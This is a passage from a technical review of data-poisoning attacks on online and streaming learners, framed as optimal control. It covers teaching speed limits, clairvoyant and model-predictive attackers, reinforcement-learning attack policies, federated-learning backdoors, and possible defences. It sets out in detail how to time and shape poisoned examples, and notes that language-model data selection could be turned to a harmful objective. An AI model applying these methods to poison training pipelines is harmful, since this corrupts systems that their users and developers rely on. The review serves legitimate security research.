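How fast a teacher can move the model depends strongly on the direction. When both bounds are 1 and the model is at distance $r$ from the origin, the learner's equation gives a top speed of $1+r$ straight inwards, 1 sideways and, if $r$ exceeds ½, $1/(4r)$ straight outwards. At the target $(1,0)$, the top speed is 2 inwards, 1 sideways and ¼ outwards.

The limit on labels makes it harder to lengthen the weights than to shorten them. To lengthen them, the teacher needs an example on which the model predicts a positive number that is too small. But a model with long weights already predicts a value near or above 1 for any sizeable input in its own direction, so the error is small or has the wrong sign. Shortening the weights is easy because the model's prediction then has the opposite sign to the label, which makes the error large.

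In the first task, the straight line from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$ passes within 0.71 of the origin and then has to move away from it again, which takes about 172 steps in all. The quarter circle between the same points is 11 per cent longer but takes only about 157 steps, because the model can follow it at speed 1 all the way, using inputs at right angles to the weights. The best sequence that Lessard and colleagues found takes 151.

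The greedy teacher has the same problem, but worse. It drives the weights along the fast direction, which brings them close to the target early on but leaves them on the line between the origin and the target, where they can only move straight outward. A planned path can approach from the side instead. The growth in the weights' length depends only on $w^\top x$, so a full-length input tilted sideways lengthens the weights as quickly as a short input pointing straight outward, and also turns them. The optimised sequences used full-length inputs throughout, while both simpler teachers shortened theirs as they approached the target.

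### What a poisoner cannot copy

The teacher in these results chooses every example in the stream. A poisoner usually shares the stream with honest customers, so they may need far more steps than the minimum to steer the learner to the chosen model, or may never succeed. Zhang calls the assumption of an unconstrained attacker strong, says it makes defence hopeless, and uses it only to lay the mathematical groundwork for studying more restricted attackers.

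The teacher also faces no penalty for choosing unusual examples. Every label can be at its limit and, on most paths, every input is too. A kettle seller who did this would submit the most extreme reviews the form allows, one after another, and even a crude check on input size would catch them. As with the running mean, limiting the data that the learner accepts slows this attack. The maximum growth rate of the weights' squared length is proportional to $R_y^2$, so halving the largest label that the learner accepts cuts that rate to a quarter.

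Lessard and colleagues also assume that the teacher knows the starting weights, the update rule and the bounds exactly, and they compute a fixed list of examples. They warn that following such a list without correction wouldn't produce the expected weights even in simulation, because small numerical errors accumulate. They suggest computing the path in advance and correcting course along the way, as engineers have done for autonomous model race cars, but leave this to future work.

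Greedy teachers need less information. Liu and colleagues tested one that sees only the learner's outputs, and another that trains an imitation of the learner while teaching it. In classifying handwritten digits, the imitating teacher was almost as fast as one with full access, though it had no access to the learner's representation of the images. The outputs-only teacher did poorly with a support vector machine. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) calls its method for teachers and learners with different representations a stepping stone towards teaching a learner whose workings are hidden. For an attacker, partial knowledge seems to be a smaller obstacle than honest data or the risk of detection.

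### Other losses and neural networks

Lessard and colleagues prove the plane theorem only for the squared loss. Part of the argument should carry over to other linear learners, such as the shop's logistic filter, because their updates are also multiples of the input, and the multiplier depends on the input only through $w^\top x$. Neural networks lack this structure, so researchers have had to shrink the problem in other ways.

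When a network has very many inputs, random fluctuations average out and a handful of summary numbers describe the whole of training. Mignacco and Mori (2025) use this to study two-layer networks in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*. They replace the weights with a few measures of overlap, for instance between the network and the rule that generated the labels, and apply both Pontryagin's principle and direct methods to these measures. Their controls include the learning rate and the order in which easy and hard examples appear. They note that schedules chosen greedily at each step can be much better than constant ones, but don't generally give the best final performance.

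Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026), in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, apply the same approach to a linear classifier that sees a stream of unlabelled examples and chooses which ones to have labelled. Their analysis tracks two numbers instead of all the weights. When the learner could get labels for only a fraction of the stream, a schedule optimised over the whole stream gave a lower final error than the greedy rule, though the optimisation isn't convex and the schedule may not be the best one. They also give an example in which the greedy rule fails. Suppose each mistake carries a penalty of 1 and each label a penalty of more than ½. An untrained learner that looks one step ahead never requests a label, because guessing carries an average penalty of only ½, and so it never learns.

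For large networks, most work has kept the greedy rule. *Nonparametric Teaching for Graph Property Learners* (2025) extends it to networks that operate on graphs. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by repeatedly choosing the training sequences on which the model's output is furthest from the correct answer. This cut the time needed to fine-tune language models by 13 per cent and to train image models from scratch by 21 per cent. Those savings are small compared with the gains for linear models, but this teacher can only pick from existing data and is meant to produce good general performance, not one exact set of weights.

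*Controlled Descent Training* (2023) comes closer to the poisoner's situation, because its control input is a set of artificial labels. It approximates the network with a linear model around the current weights and solves a control problem for that model, so its guarantees are only local. Faster training also made overfitting worse.

*Data Selection via Optimal Control for Language Models* is the largest application of Pontryagin's principle. It computes the co-state backwards through training. At the last step, the co-state equals the gradient of the loss that the developers want to reduce. Each earlier value is the next step's value plus the gradient at the current step, corrected for the effect of the update between them. A training example scores highly if its gradients line up with the co-state over training. The conditions don't require the loss to be benign, so an attacker could in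 principle substitute a harmful objective. The full calculation takes far too much compute for a large model, so the researchers ran a shortened version on a small model and a sample of the data, then trained a second small model to predict the scores for the rest. Language models with 1.7 billion parameters trained about twice as fast on the data selected this way.

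## What can an attacker do who knows the whole stream in advance?

An attacker who knows every honest example still to come can treat the stream as one long calculation and search it for the most damaging changes. Wang and Chaudhuri posed this problem for a linear classifier that learns by online gradient descent. Their attacker may replace at most $K$ of the $T$ examples. The learner pulls each arriving example back into a fixed region $\mathcal{F}$, which in their experiments allows every signal a value between −1 and 1. In the semi-online case, the attacker solves

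$$\max_{S} \; f(w_T) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |S \setminus S_{\text{clean}}| \le K, \;\; S_t \in \mathcal{F}, \;\; w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\big(\nabla \ell(w_t, S_t) + \rho\, w_t\big)$$

Here $S_{\text{clean}}$ is the honest stream, $S$ is the altered one, $f$ is the classifier's error rate and $\rho$ is the strength of regularisation.

The attacker has to decide which examples to alter and what to replace them with. There are about $10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 examples out of 400, so trying them all is impossible.

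### One backward pass gives every gradient

A batch attacker can calculate the effect of a change from the finished model alone, because that model is at a minimum of the loss. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, quote the standard approximation for removing example $z_j$ from a set of $N$:

$$\hat\theta_{-j} - \hat\theta \approx \tfrac{1}{N}\, \hat H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z_j; \hat\theta)$$

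$\hat H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum. The example's position appears nowhere in the formula.

This shortcut fails on a stream, where the effect of a change has to pass through every later update. For logistic regression, a small shift in $w_t$ reaches $w_{t+1}$ multiplied by the matrix

$$A_t = (1 - \rho\,\eta_t)\, I - \eta_t\, s_t(1 - s_t)\, x_t x_t^\top$$

where $s_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the label $y_t$. (Wang and Chaudhuri's appendix has $2\rho$ in place of $\rho$, which doesn't match the regulariser they define.)

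The attacker can run these multiplications backwards. Let $F$ be a smooth stand-in for $f$, and let $p_t$ measure how sensitive the final objective is to the weights at time $t$. Then

$$p_T = \nabla F(w_T), \qquad p_t = A_t\, p_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial F(w_T)}{\partial x_t} = \Big(\frac{\partial w_{t+1}}{\partial x_t}\Big)^{\!\top} p_{t+1}$$

The vector $p_t$ corresponds to the co-state in Pontryagin's principle. With 400 examples, multiplying out each chain separately would take about 80,000 matrix-vector products, while the recursion takes about 400. Wang and Chaudhuri put the total at $O(Td^2)$ operations for $d$ signals. The recursion can be even faster for a linear learner, because $A_t$ is a multiple of the identity minus a single outer product, so multiplying by it takes only about $d$ operations. For the fully-online objective, the attacker adds $\nabla F(w_t)$ to $p_t$ at each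 step of the backward recursion.

The recursion also works for neural networks and for purposes other than attacks. Hara and colleagues used it to find harmful training examples in neural networks, storing every intermediate model during training. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) avoids this storage by running the training procedure in reverse. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, store a few models and re-run training to recover the rest, which lets them handle models with billions of parameters. Their poisoning attack cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 92 to 78 per cent, while the best earlier attack had cut it only to 91. They had to fix the order of the data and all other randomness. They also had to modify the training routines first,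 because ordinary ones often give infinite or useless gradients.

### The attacks

Gradient ascent doesn't work on the error rate, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves every prediction the same. Wang and Chaudhuri instead use the logistic loss on a separate validation set of 200 examples. Maximising that loss directly can get stuck at a classifier that gives every example the same label. They address this with *label inversion*, which reverses the validation labels and minimises the loss on those instead.

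Maximising the ordinary loss and minimising the loss with inverted labels both favour wrong predictions, but the second concentrates on examples that the classifier still gets right. If the classifier gets an example right with a margin $y\,w^\top x$ of 3, that example's weight in the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.05 under the ordinary loss and 0.95 under the inverted one.

Wang and Chaudhuri propose three shortcuts for choosing which positions to alter. The greedy *Incremental Attack* calculates the gradient at every position, moves the example with the largest gradient a small step along that gradient, and repeats until it has altered $K$ different examples or stops improving. This takes many iterations and can end at a poor local optimum. The *Interval Attack* alters $K$ consecutive examples. It slides this window along the stream, optimises the contents at each position, and keeps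 the most damaging result.

The *Teach-and-Reinforce Attack* is meant for attackers who care about every model the learner produces during the stream. It uses a share $\alpha$ of the allowed changes on the first examples and spaces the rest evenly over the remaining stream. With 40 changes in a stream of 400 and $\alpha = 0.25$, the attacker alters the first 10 examples and every thirteenth one after that. Wang and Chaudhuri tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.75 and kept the best.

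### Does knowing the order help?

They tested the attacks on a two-dimensional synthetic problem, two image tasks (distinguishing 1s from 7s and sandals from boots) and the Spambase emails. Each stream had 400 examples. The learner started from a classifier trained on separate data and reached over 90 per cent accuracy on every clean stream. They tried a constant learning rate, one that fell slowly, as $1/\sqrt{t}$, and one that fell faster, as $1/t$. Every result is an average over eight runs.

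Two simpler attacks served as baselines. One used a batch method designed for support vector machines and put the resulting examples at random positions in the stream. The other flipped the labels of $K$ examples at the start, at the end or at random, whichever worked best. The best online attack beat both. The Incremental and Interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, and Teach-and-Reinforce did the most damage over the whole stream.

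The online attacks were highly effective on every problem except the two-dimensional one, probably in part because of the permitted region. When every signal can lie between −1 and 1, an example with 50 signals, as in the image tasks, can be five times as long as one with two, so it can push the weights much further.

Wang and Chaudhuri conclude that attackers who exploit the order of the stream do better than those who ignore it. Their comparison supports this only loosely, because the order-blind attacker had other handicaps, including that it designed its examples for a different kind of learner, one that trains until its loss reaches a minimum. A cleaner test would keep the altered examples the same and change only their positions.

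### Why the best position depends on the learning rate

The attacks chose these positions:

| Learning rate | Attacker cares about | Incremental | Interval | Teach-and-Reinforce: share at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | Final model | End | End | 0 |
| Constant | Every model | Start; more spread out on images | Start | 0.25 on images, 0.75 otherwise |
| Slow decay | Final model | End | End | 0 |
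| Slow decay | Every model | Start; more spread out on images | Start | 0 on images, 0.75 otherwise |
| Fast decay | Final model | Start | Start | 0.75 |
| Fast decay | Every model | Start | Start | 0.75 |

A short calculation accounts for most of this. It is an illustration and doesn't come from Wang and Chaudhuri, though it uses the formula of Hara and colleagues reduced to a single direction. Suppose the loss has the same curvature $c$ at every example. Then, to a first approximation, the influence of example $i$ on the final weights is proportional to

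$$\eta_i \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} \big(1 - \eta_j(\rho + c)\big)$$

The first factor is the size of the learner's step on the example. The product is the fraction of that step that remains after all later updates. The table below uses $\rho = 0.4$, $c = 1$, $T = 400$ and the learning rates from the image tasks.

| Learning rate at step $t$ | First and last example | Share of all influence held by the best 40 positions |
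| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.005$ | The last counts 16 times as much | 26% (the last 40) |
| $0.1/\sqrt{t}$ | The last counts 10 times as much | 25% (the last 40) |
| $0.25/t$ | The first counts 55 times as much | 39% (the first 40) |

An attacker who picks 40 positions at random gets 10 per cent of the influence on average, so choosing well multiplies that share by 2.5 to 4. The higher share under fast decay fits Wang and Chaudhuri's finding that all three attacks worked best against that schedule.

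These ratios depend on the curvature, which varies from one data set to another. With no curvature, the first example would count about four times as much as the last under the slow schedule. Under the fast schedule, where the learning rate is $b/t$, influence changes with position roughly as $i^{\,b(\rho+c)-1}$, so every example counts the same if $b(\rho + c) = 1$, and later ones count more if $b(\rho + c) > 1$. Wang and Chaudhuri used $b = 0.5$ on Spambase, so with the same curvature of 1, the first email would count only about 7 times as much as the last.

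An early change can affect more models, which matters to an attacker who cares about all of them. But with the constant rate, the two-hundredth example's total influence on the 400 models is still 80 per cent of the first's, and only the last 90 or so examples have less than half the first's influence. The attacker therefore has many good positions to choose from, which may be why the Incremental Attack sometimes spread its changes out.

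Wang and Chaudhuri recommend learners in which no model depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest classifying with the average of the weights over the second half of the stream so far, but leave open how well this would resist attack. In the constant-rate illustration, averaging roughly halves the greatest influence any one example can have, and the most influential example is now in the middle of the stream instead of at the end. This makes an attack harder, but an attacker who knows about the averaging can concentrate on the middle.

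### Other attacks on streaming classifiers

A year earlier, Burkard and Lagesse (2017), in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Their targeted attack makes the final classifier get one chosen input wrong. They also examined how the attack affects the usual performance measures and proposed a new measure for detecting it in progress. A new measure makes sense because a classifier can fail on one kettle review without any visible drop in overall accuracy.

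They say that attacks of this kind on data streams had not been studied, but Lin and Chan (2014), in *Causative attack to Incremental Support Vector Machine*, had already considered support vector machines that learn incrementally.

More recent work has moved towards larger models and live systems. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) describes the usual real-time attack as choosing one poisoned batch, and proposes using earlier batches to make the model more vulnerable to that batch.

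*Online AutoML* tests much cruder attacks on five tree-based classifiers that learn from the network traffic of connected devices. Randomly changing 40 per cent of the labels cut one classifier's accuracy from 90 to 19 per cent and another's from 94 to 29. Two others stayed at 94 per cent, but a classifier that always gives the most common answer would score the same, so they had probably learned little that an attack could destroy. The study leaves repeated runs to future work and its attacker does not plan, so the results show little about how much foresight helps an attacker.

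### How much is foresight worth?

Zhang and colleagues classify both the support vector machine attack and Wang and Chaudhuri's attack as clairvoyant, meaning that the attacker knows the whole stream in advance. Wang and colleagues kept the clairvoyant attacker in their follow-up because it is easier to analyse, and called the attacker who sees only the past messier but more realistic.

The usual reason for assuming a clairvoyant attacker is to find the worst case, which requires the best possible clairvoyant attack. Gradient ascent finds a local optimum, and the three shortcuts search only a small part of the possible positions, so their results give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker with foresight can do. A learner that withstands these attacks could still fail against a better one, perhaps even one without foresight.

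Knowing the stream in advance matters less, though, when the attacker cares only about the final model and the best positions to poison are at the end. An attacker who replaces the last 40 examples has no clean examples left to predict, and needs to know only the current model, the update rule and when training stops. The kettle seller could learn the stopping date if the shop announced that it would freeze its filter for Christmas.

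Wang and colleagues analyse almost exactly this attack. Their *SimplisticAttack* waits until the clean stream has ended, then adds examples that all point from the current weights towards the target model. If the only defence is a limit $R$ on the length of each example, the number of examples needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the target grows only with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The constant factor grows like $1/(\eta R)$ when $R$ is small, so a low learning rate $\eta$ still makes the attack slow. The filters that stop it exclude examples that point in the required direction.

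Knowing the stream in advance should help more when the attacker has to act early, either because the learning rate falls fast or because the attack is judged on every model the learner produces, not only the last. Unaltered examples will then arrive after the altered ones, and the attacker has to allow for their effect. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that attackers without this knowledge did considerable damage when the classification problem was hard. When the classes were well separated, the learner's defences worked well against the same attackers.

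## How can an attacker plan without knowing the data to come?

The kettle seller can't read next month's reviews, but can use last month's to estimate what they will look like. Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that use this idea. They assume that clean examples arrive independently from a fixed distribution $P$, so an attacker who has watched the stream for a while can estimate $P$ and use the estimate to plan. The attacker's costs are the same as in the decision process described earlier.

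### Planning ahead and acting once

The first attack uses *model predictive control* (MPC), a standard method in the car, aerospace and petrochemical industries. Each time a clean example arrives, the attacker does the following:

1. It adds the example to its record of past examples. This record serves as the estimate $\hat P_t$.
2. It draws examples at random from the record to make up one imaginary future, long enough for a plan of $h$ steps.
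3. It searches for the $h$ altered examples that would cost least in that future:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+h-1}} \; \sum_{\tau=t}^{t+h-1} \gamma^{\tau-t}\, g(\theta_\tau, z_\tau, a_\tau) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_{\tau+1} = f(\theta_\tau, a_\tau)$$

4. It passes the first altered example, $a_t$, to the learner and throws the rest of the plan away.
5. The learner updates, the next clean example arrives, and the attacker starts again from the learner's new parameters.

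Step 3 uses nonlinear programming, the technique used earlier to find the short teaching sequences. The number of unknowns is $h$ times the number of signals, so a plan of 80 steps with 30 signals has 2,400 unknowns. The problem isn't convex, and the solver looks only for a local optimum.

Zhang and colleagues mention averaging over several imagined futures, but found that planning with one was enough. This is probably because their attacker can alter every example, so the learner trains only on what the attacker passes on. Future clean examples matter only because they determine the penalty for each alteration. In the earlier running-mean example, where that penalty is a squared distance, the best policy depends on $P$ only through its mean. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker could alter only a limited number of examples, and the learner trained on the rest unchanged, so a wrong guess about the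 future would probably have hurt the attack more.

### Learning a policy beforehand

MPC solves a new optimisation problem for every example. An attacker can instead learn an attack policy once and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues did this with *deep deterministic policy gradient* (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for actions that can take any value in a continuous range.

DDPG trains two neural networks in a simulation of the attack, with clean examples drawn from the attacker's record. The *actor* takes the learner's current parameters and the incoming example, and outputs an altered example. The *critic* estimates the total discounted cost that will follow from a given alteration in a given state. After each simulated step, DDPG moves the critic's estimate towards the cost of that step plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state, following the Bellman equation. It then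 adjusts the actor towards alterations with a lower estimated cost. Zhang and colleagues trained the policy before the attack and then kept it fixed.

The MPC attacker needs a formula for the learner's update rule to put into the solver, but the DDPG attacker doesn't. The 2019 preprint concludes that DDPG also works when the update rule is unknown. The version published in 2020, at the conference Learning for Dynamics and Control, omits that claim, though Zhang's 2021 thesis keeps it.

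An attacker who doesn't know the learner's update rule still has to practise on either a working copy of the learner or the real one, where every practice run is a real attack. The attacker also has to be able to read the learner's current parameters, because the finished policy takes them as input at every step. The experiments don't test attacks with an unknown update rule, because the simulation used the true one.

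### Five attackers on one stream

In the simplest experiment, the learner was an online version of *soft k-means*, which sorts unlabelled data into groups and keeps a centre for each. Every new number pulls all the centres towards it, the nearest one most strongly. The clean numbers came from two overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and +1. The learner's centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted them at −3 and +3, so it had to push them outwards, against the pull of the clean data.

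Zhang and colleagues ran five attackers on the same stream of 500 numbers, with a learning rate of 0.01, $\lambda = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The MPC attacker planned 100 steps ahead according to the paper's text, but the published figure labels its curve 80.

| Attacker | Discounted total cost | Share of the clairvoyant's saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 3,643 | 0% |
| Greedy | 3,372 | 11% |
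| DDPG | 1,267 | 99.5% |
| MPC | 1,265 | 99.6% |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 | 100% |

Knowing all 500 numbers in advance reduced the attacker's cost by less than one per cent. Planning ahead made a much larger difference. The greedy attacker made only slight changes, because it considered each change's benefit only one step ahead, and it never got the centres near the target. The MPC and DDPG attackers made large changes early, which moved the centres quickly towards the target, and then needed only small changes to hold them there.

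### Ten tasks with real data

Zhang and colleagues then ran the same attackers on ten tasks, five with online logistic regression and five with soft k-means. The data included measurements of banknotes and wheat seeds, sonar readings, and handwritten digits. When the data had more than 30 signals, they first compressed them to 30. They drew the starting model and the target at random. In the logistic regression tasks, the attacker could change the signals but not the labels. Each attack lasted 300 steps, and the MPC and DDPG attackers each received 1,000 clean examples beforehand.

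They also tried to equalise computing time. Training the DDPG policy took 24 hours on a desktop processor, so they chose the longest planning horizon that would let MPC finish all 300 steps in the same time, at just under five minutes per example. The horizon was 80 steps on seven tasks but only 20 on the other three, which were logistic regression on heart-monitor recordings, sonar readings and digits.

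On the seven tasks where MPC planned 80 steps ahead, it matched the clairvoyant attacker. DDPG came close to the clairvoyant attacker on most tasks, and beat MPC on the three where MPC could plan only 20 steps ahead. The greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack on all ten tasks.

The cost curves show why a short horizon weakens an attack. On four of the logistic regression tasks, the planned attacks had a higher cost than no attack for about the first 50 steps, and their total cost started to fall much faster only after that. It's as if the kettle seller bought many reviews in the first week and only a few each week afterwards. The MPC attacker with a horizon of 20 only partly followed this strategy, behaving somewhere between the greedy attack and the full plan.

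The running-mean example gives a sense of the size of this effect. An early push moves the mean, but the effect fades by one per cent per step and discounting takes off another one per cent. About a third of a push's total benefit arrives within 20 steps, and about 80 per cent within 80. Solving that example for an attacker who replans at every step, with the same $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ as before, gives:

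| Planning horizon | First push | Where the mean settles (target 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 0.62 |
| 80 | 2.41 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 2.47 | 0.83 |

The poor results at a horizon of 20 are therefore due more to the limit on computing than to the method, and an attacker with a faster computer could plan further ahead. The published version drops the 24-hour figure. It also recommends MPC for problems of moderate size where the learner updates rarely, such as once a day, and DDPG for large problems where the learner updates too often for the attacker to replan.

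### How much was really unknown?

The future data in these experiments are fairly easy to guess. Zhang and colleagues created each stream by drawing repeatedly from a fixed data set, and gave the attackers 1,000 earlier draws from the same set. The sonar and seed data sets each contain just over 200 examples, so an attacker given 1,000 draws would already have seen about 99 per cent of them, but would not know the order in which they would arrive.

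That can't be the whole explanation, because MPC also matched the clairvoyant attacker at clustering handwritten 1s and 7s, and the standard training set has about 13,000 of those. But the data distribution stayed the same during every attack. In a real shop, it would shift as new products arrive and customers change how they write. An MPC attacker could adapt by dropping old examples from its record, while a fixed policy would remain suited to the old distribution. Neither the theory nor the experiments cover shifting distributions.

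Each cost also comes from a single stream, so chance could explain small differences between attackers, such as 1,265 versus 1,267, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between those figures and 3,372.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attacker loses by not knowing $P$. Let $\hat\phi$ be the best policy for the estimated distribution and $\phi^*$ the best policy for the true one. If the cost of any single step lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, then in every state

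$$V^{\hat\phi}(s) - V^{\phi^*}(s) \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\, \varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \|\hat P - P\|_1$$

The estimation error $\varepsilon$ is the sum of the differences between the two distributions over all possible examples. It ranges from 0 for a perfect estimate to 2 for a completely wrong one.

The total discounted cost of any policy is at most $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the total when every step has the maximum cost. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only when it is below that figure, which requires $\varepsilon < (1-\gamma)/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.01. An attacker who estimates a distribution over 200 equally likely examples from 1,000 observations will typically have an error of about 0.35.

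A second version of the theorem replaces $\varepsilon$ with the number of observations, $n$. For a stream drawn from $N$ distinct examples, the loss is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big((N+1)\ln 2 + \ln \tfrac{1}{\delta}\Big)}$$

For 200 distinct examples and 95 per cent confidence, this bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 2.8 million observations. With the 1,000 observations used in the experiments, it is 53 times that loss.

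Part of the problem is the proof technique, which builds on a standard result in reinforcement learning called the *simulation lemma*. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the estimated and true futures drift apart by the same amount at every step without end, until the error covers more than the whole probability. They instead track how much the two futures still overlap. If the estimate misplaces at most $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability at each step, an overlap of at least $(1-\varepsilon/2)^t$ remains after $t$ steps. Applying their result to the attack gives

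$$V^{\hat\phi}(s) - V^{\phi^*}(s) \;\le\; 2\,C_{\max}\left[\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}\right]$$

This doubles the permitted error to about 0.02 and cuts the required observations to about 0.7 million, which is still 700 times as many as the attackers had.

Lobel and Parr also prove that nobody can improve their basic result, which compares the cost of one fixed policy under two models. Their worst case is a system that yields reward forever, together with a faulty model in which each step carries a small risk of falling into a permanent state with no reward. Poisoning a slow learner is different because no single clean example could change the learner permanently, and the attacker can alter each example before it arrives. In the running-mean example, the attacker needs to know only the mean of the clean data, which can be estimated from 1,000 observations to within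 about 3 per cent of a standard deviation. A more useful guarantee would have to rely on such facts about the learner.

The theorem also compares exactly optimal policies, while MPC truncates its plan and searches locally, and DDPG only approximates a good policy. So the support for the claim that an attacker can do nearly as well without seeing future data comes mainly from the experiments, which are limited.

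### Later learned attacks

Margiotta and colleagues trained attack policies with TD3, a later refinement of DDPG, against a linear model, a single artificial neuron and a two-layer network. Each training run for the linear model covered 40,000 learner updates, far more than the attacks of Zhang and colleagues. For the two-layer network, the policy received only the last layer's weights, so the attacker needs less access and the learning problem is smaller.

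Most of the other work has been on federated learning, where the control input is usually a harmful update sent to the server rather than an altered example. The assumption that the attacker knows the current model is much more plausible in this setting than for the kettle seller, who has no obvious way to read the filter's weights. In federated learning, the server sends the current model to the participants it selects.

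Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, criticise earlier attacks based on reinforcement learning, including that of Zhang and colleagues, for typically assuming an accurate simulator and unlimited training time. Their attackers build the simulator during the real training. They know the server's learning rate, its rule for combining updates, the number of participants, how often the server selects them and how long training will last. They don't have the honest participants' data, so they estimate it by looking for images that would have produced the changes they observe in the shared model.

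For a large network, a policy that chose every parameter of a harmful update would take too long to learn. Li and colleagues therefore give the policy only the last hidden layer and the number of attackers selected each round as input. It outputs three numbers, which control how far to search for a damaging update, how closely that update should resemble an honest one, and how large to make it.

In the main experiments on handwritten digits, the attacker controlled 20 of 100 participants and began the attack after 100 of 1,000 rounds. Against Krum, a defence that filters out suspicious updates, accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing among ten digits. Against a stronger defence, which limits the length of each update and then takes the median of each parameter, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent on average. Accuracy rebounded quickly under rival attacks that looked only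 one round ahead, even though those attackers could see honest participants' updates. In another test, the learned policy still worked well when the attacker controlled 8 of the 100 participants but did no significant damage with 7.

Estimating the honest data helped, but less than one might expect. In one test, attackers who trained their policy only on their own 200 images held the model's accuracy to at most about 20 per cent, and those who also used reconstructed images held it below 10 per cent. Li and colleagues prove their own limit on how much a poor estimate can weaken the attack, under assumptions that include a strongly convex loss and plain averaging of updates. Their experiments used neural networks and robust defences, so here too the theorem doesn't cover the cases tested.

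*Learning to Backdoor Federated Learning* (2023) trains a policy to plant a backdoor. It assumes similar access, including knowledge of the server's defence and the participants' training method, but not their data. It rejects learning the policy on the live system because an attacker gets too few opportunities and too little feedback there. This is a practical objection to the claim that DDPG can attack a learner whose update rule is unknown.

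Li and colleagues had suggested training a policy on many tasks so that it could adapt to new ones, partly to make attacks possible with less knowledge. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take up that approach in *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning-Based Poisoning Attack Framework Against Federated Learning*. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) instead examines attacks on the model that a reinforcement learning agent builds of its environment. It distinguishes attackers who can change that model's parameters directly from those who can influence only the data stream, and describes the second kind as more realistic.

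Planned attacks on ordinary supervised streams have received less attention. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* still lists the poisoning of incrementally updated models as future work, along with attacks that add harmful data gradually to avoid detection.

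## Is a greedy attack nearly as good as a planned one?

In the clustering test of Zhang and colleagues, a greedy attacker achieved only 11 per cent of a clairvoyant attacker's saving. Margiotta and colleagues later compared the same two kinds of attacker on a different learner and found them almost equally good. The results seem to differ because the two greedy attackers gave different weight to the next step. The disagreement matters to defenders because a greedy attack takes little computing and no long-term planning.

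### The teacher, the student and the attacker

Margiotta and colleagues work with three parties. The *teacher* is a fixed model that stands for the honest world: it labels a stream of random inputs. The *student* is the learner. It has the same form as the teacher and takes one gradient step on the squared error of each batch of $P$ examples. The attacker has a target model, also of the same form, and replaces the teacher's label $y^{\text{t}}$ with a mixture of that label and the target's label $y^*$:

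$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y^{\text{t}} + a\,y^*$$

With $a = 0$ the label stays the same, with $a = 1$ it becomes the target's label, and with $a > 1$ it goes past it. Labels are continuous here, so if the honest label of a kettle review is +1 (fake) and the seller wants −1, then $a = 0.25$ gives a label of 0.5. The shop's two buttons only give +1 or −1, but with squared error, flipping a random quarter of such labels would move the weights equally far on average.

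At every step the attacker's loss is $\tfrac12 C a^2$ for altering labels, plus half the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and the target's. Both terms are in units of the mean squared difference between the teacher's labels and the target's. $C$ sets the penalty for tampering, so a strong attack corresponds to a low $C$. The student trains on clean data until it settles, and the attack then continues indefinitely.

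### Where the student settles

Take a linear student and very large batches, so that chance averages out. Let $d$ be the fraction of the way that the student has moved from the teacher to the target. A constant mixture $a$ eventually brings the student to $d = a$, so the attacker faces the same trade-off as with the running mean and does best at

$$d = a = \frac{1}{C+1}$$

Margiotta and colleagues derive this result from Pontryagin's conditions. It assumes that the long run dominates the attacker's total cost, which is only roughly true of their experiments, where the discount factor is 0.995 and the student closes 2 per cent of the gap per step. Solving the discounted problem exactly, as for the running mean earlier, puts the student at 0.44 instead of 0.5 when $C = 1$.

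The distance changes smoothly with the price, but accuracy doesn't. Suppose the attacker wants every label reversed, so that the target's weights are the teacher's with the opposite sign. The student's weights are then $1 - 2d$ times the teacher's. At $C = 1.1$ they have shrunk to 5 per cent of their original length but still point the right way, so the student classifies every input correctly. At $C = 0.9$ they point the other way, and it gets every input wrong. Accuracy falls from 100 per cent to zero as the price drops below 1. (The paper's printed formula has the two cases swapped, but its derivation and plots agree with this order.)

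If an attack of this kind strengthened gradually, the student's outputs would shrink almost to zero before its accuracy fell. A defender who monitored only accuracy would miss this warning.

### What the greedy attacker counts

Since tampering brings no benefit until the next step, a greedy attacker has to count that step too. Margiotta and colleagues have the attacker minimise

$$g_{\text{per}}(a_t) + \kappa\, g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_{t+1})$$

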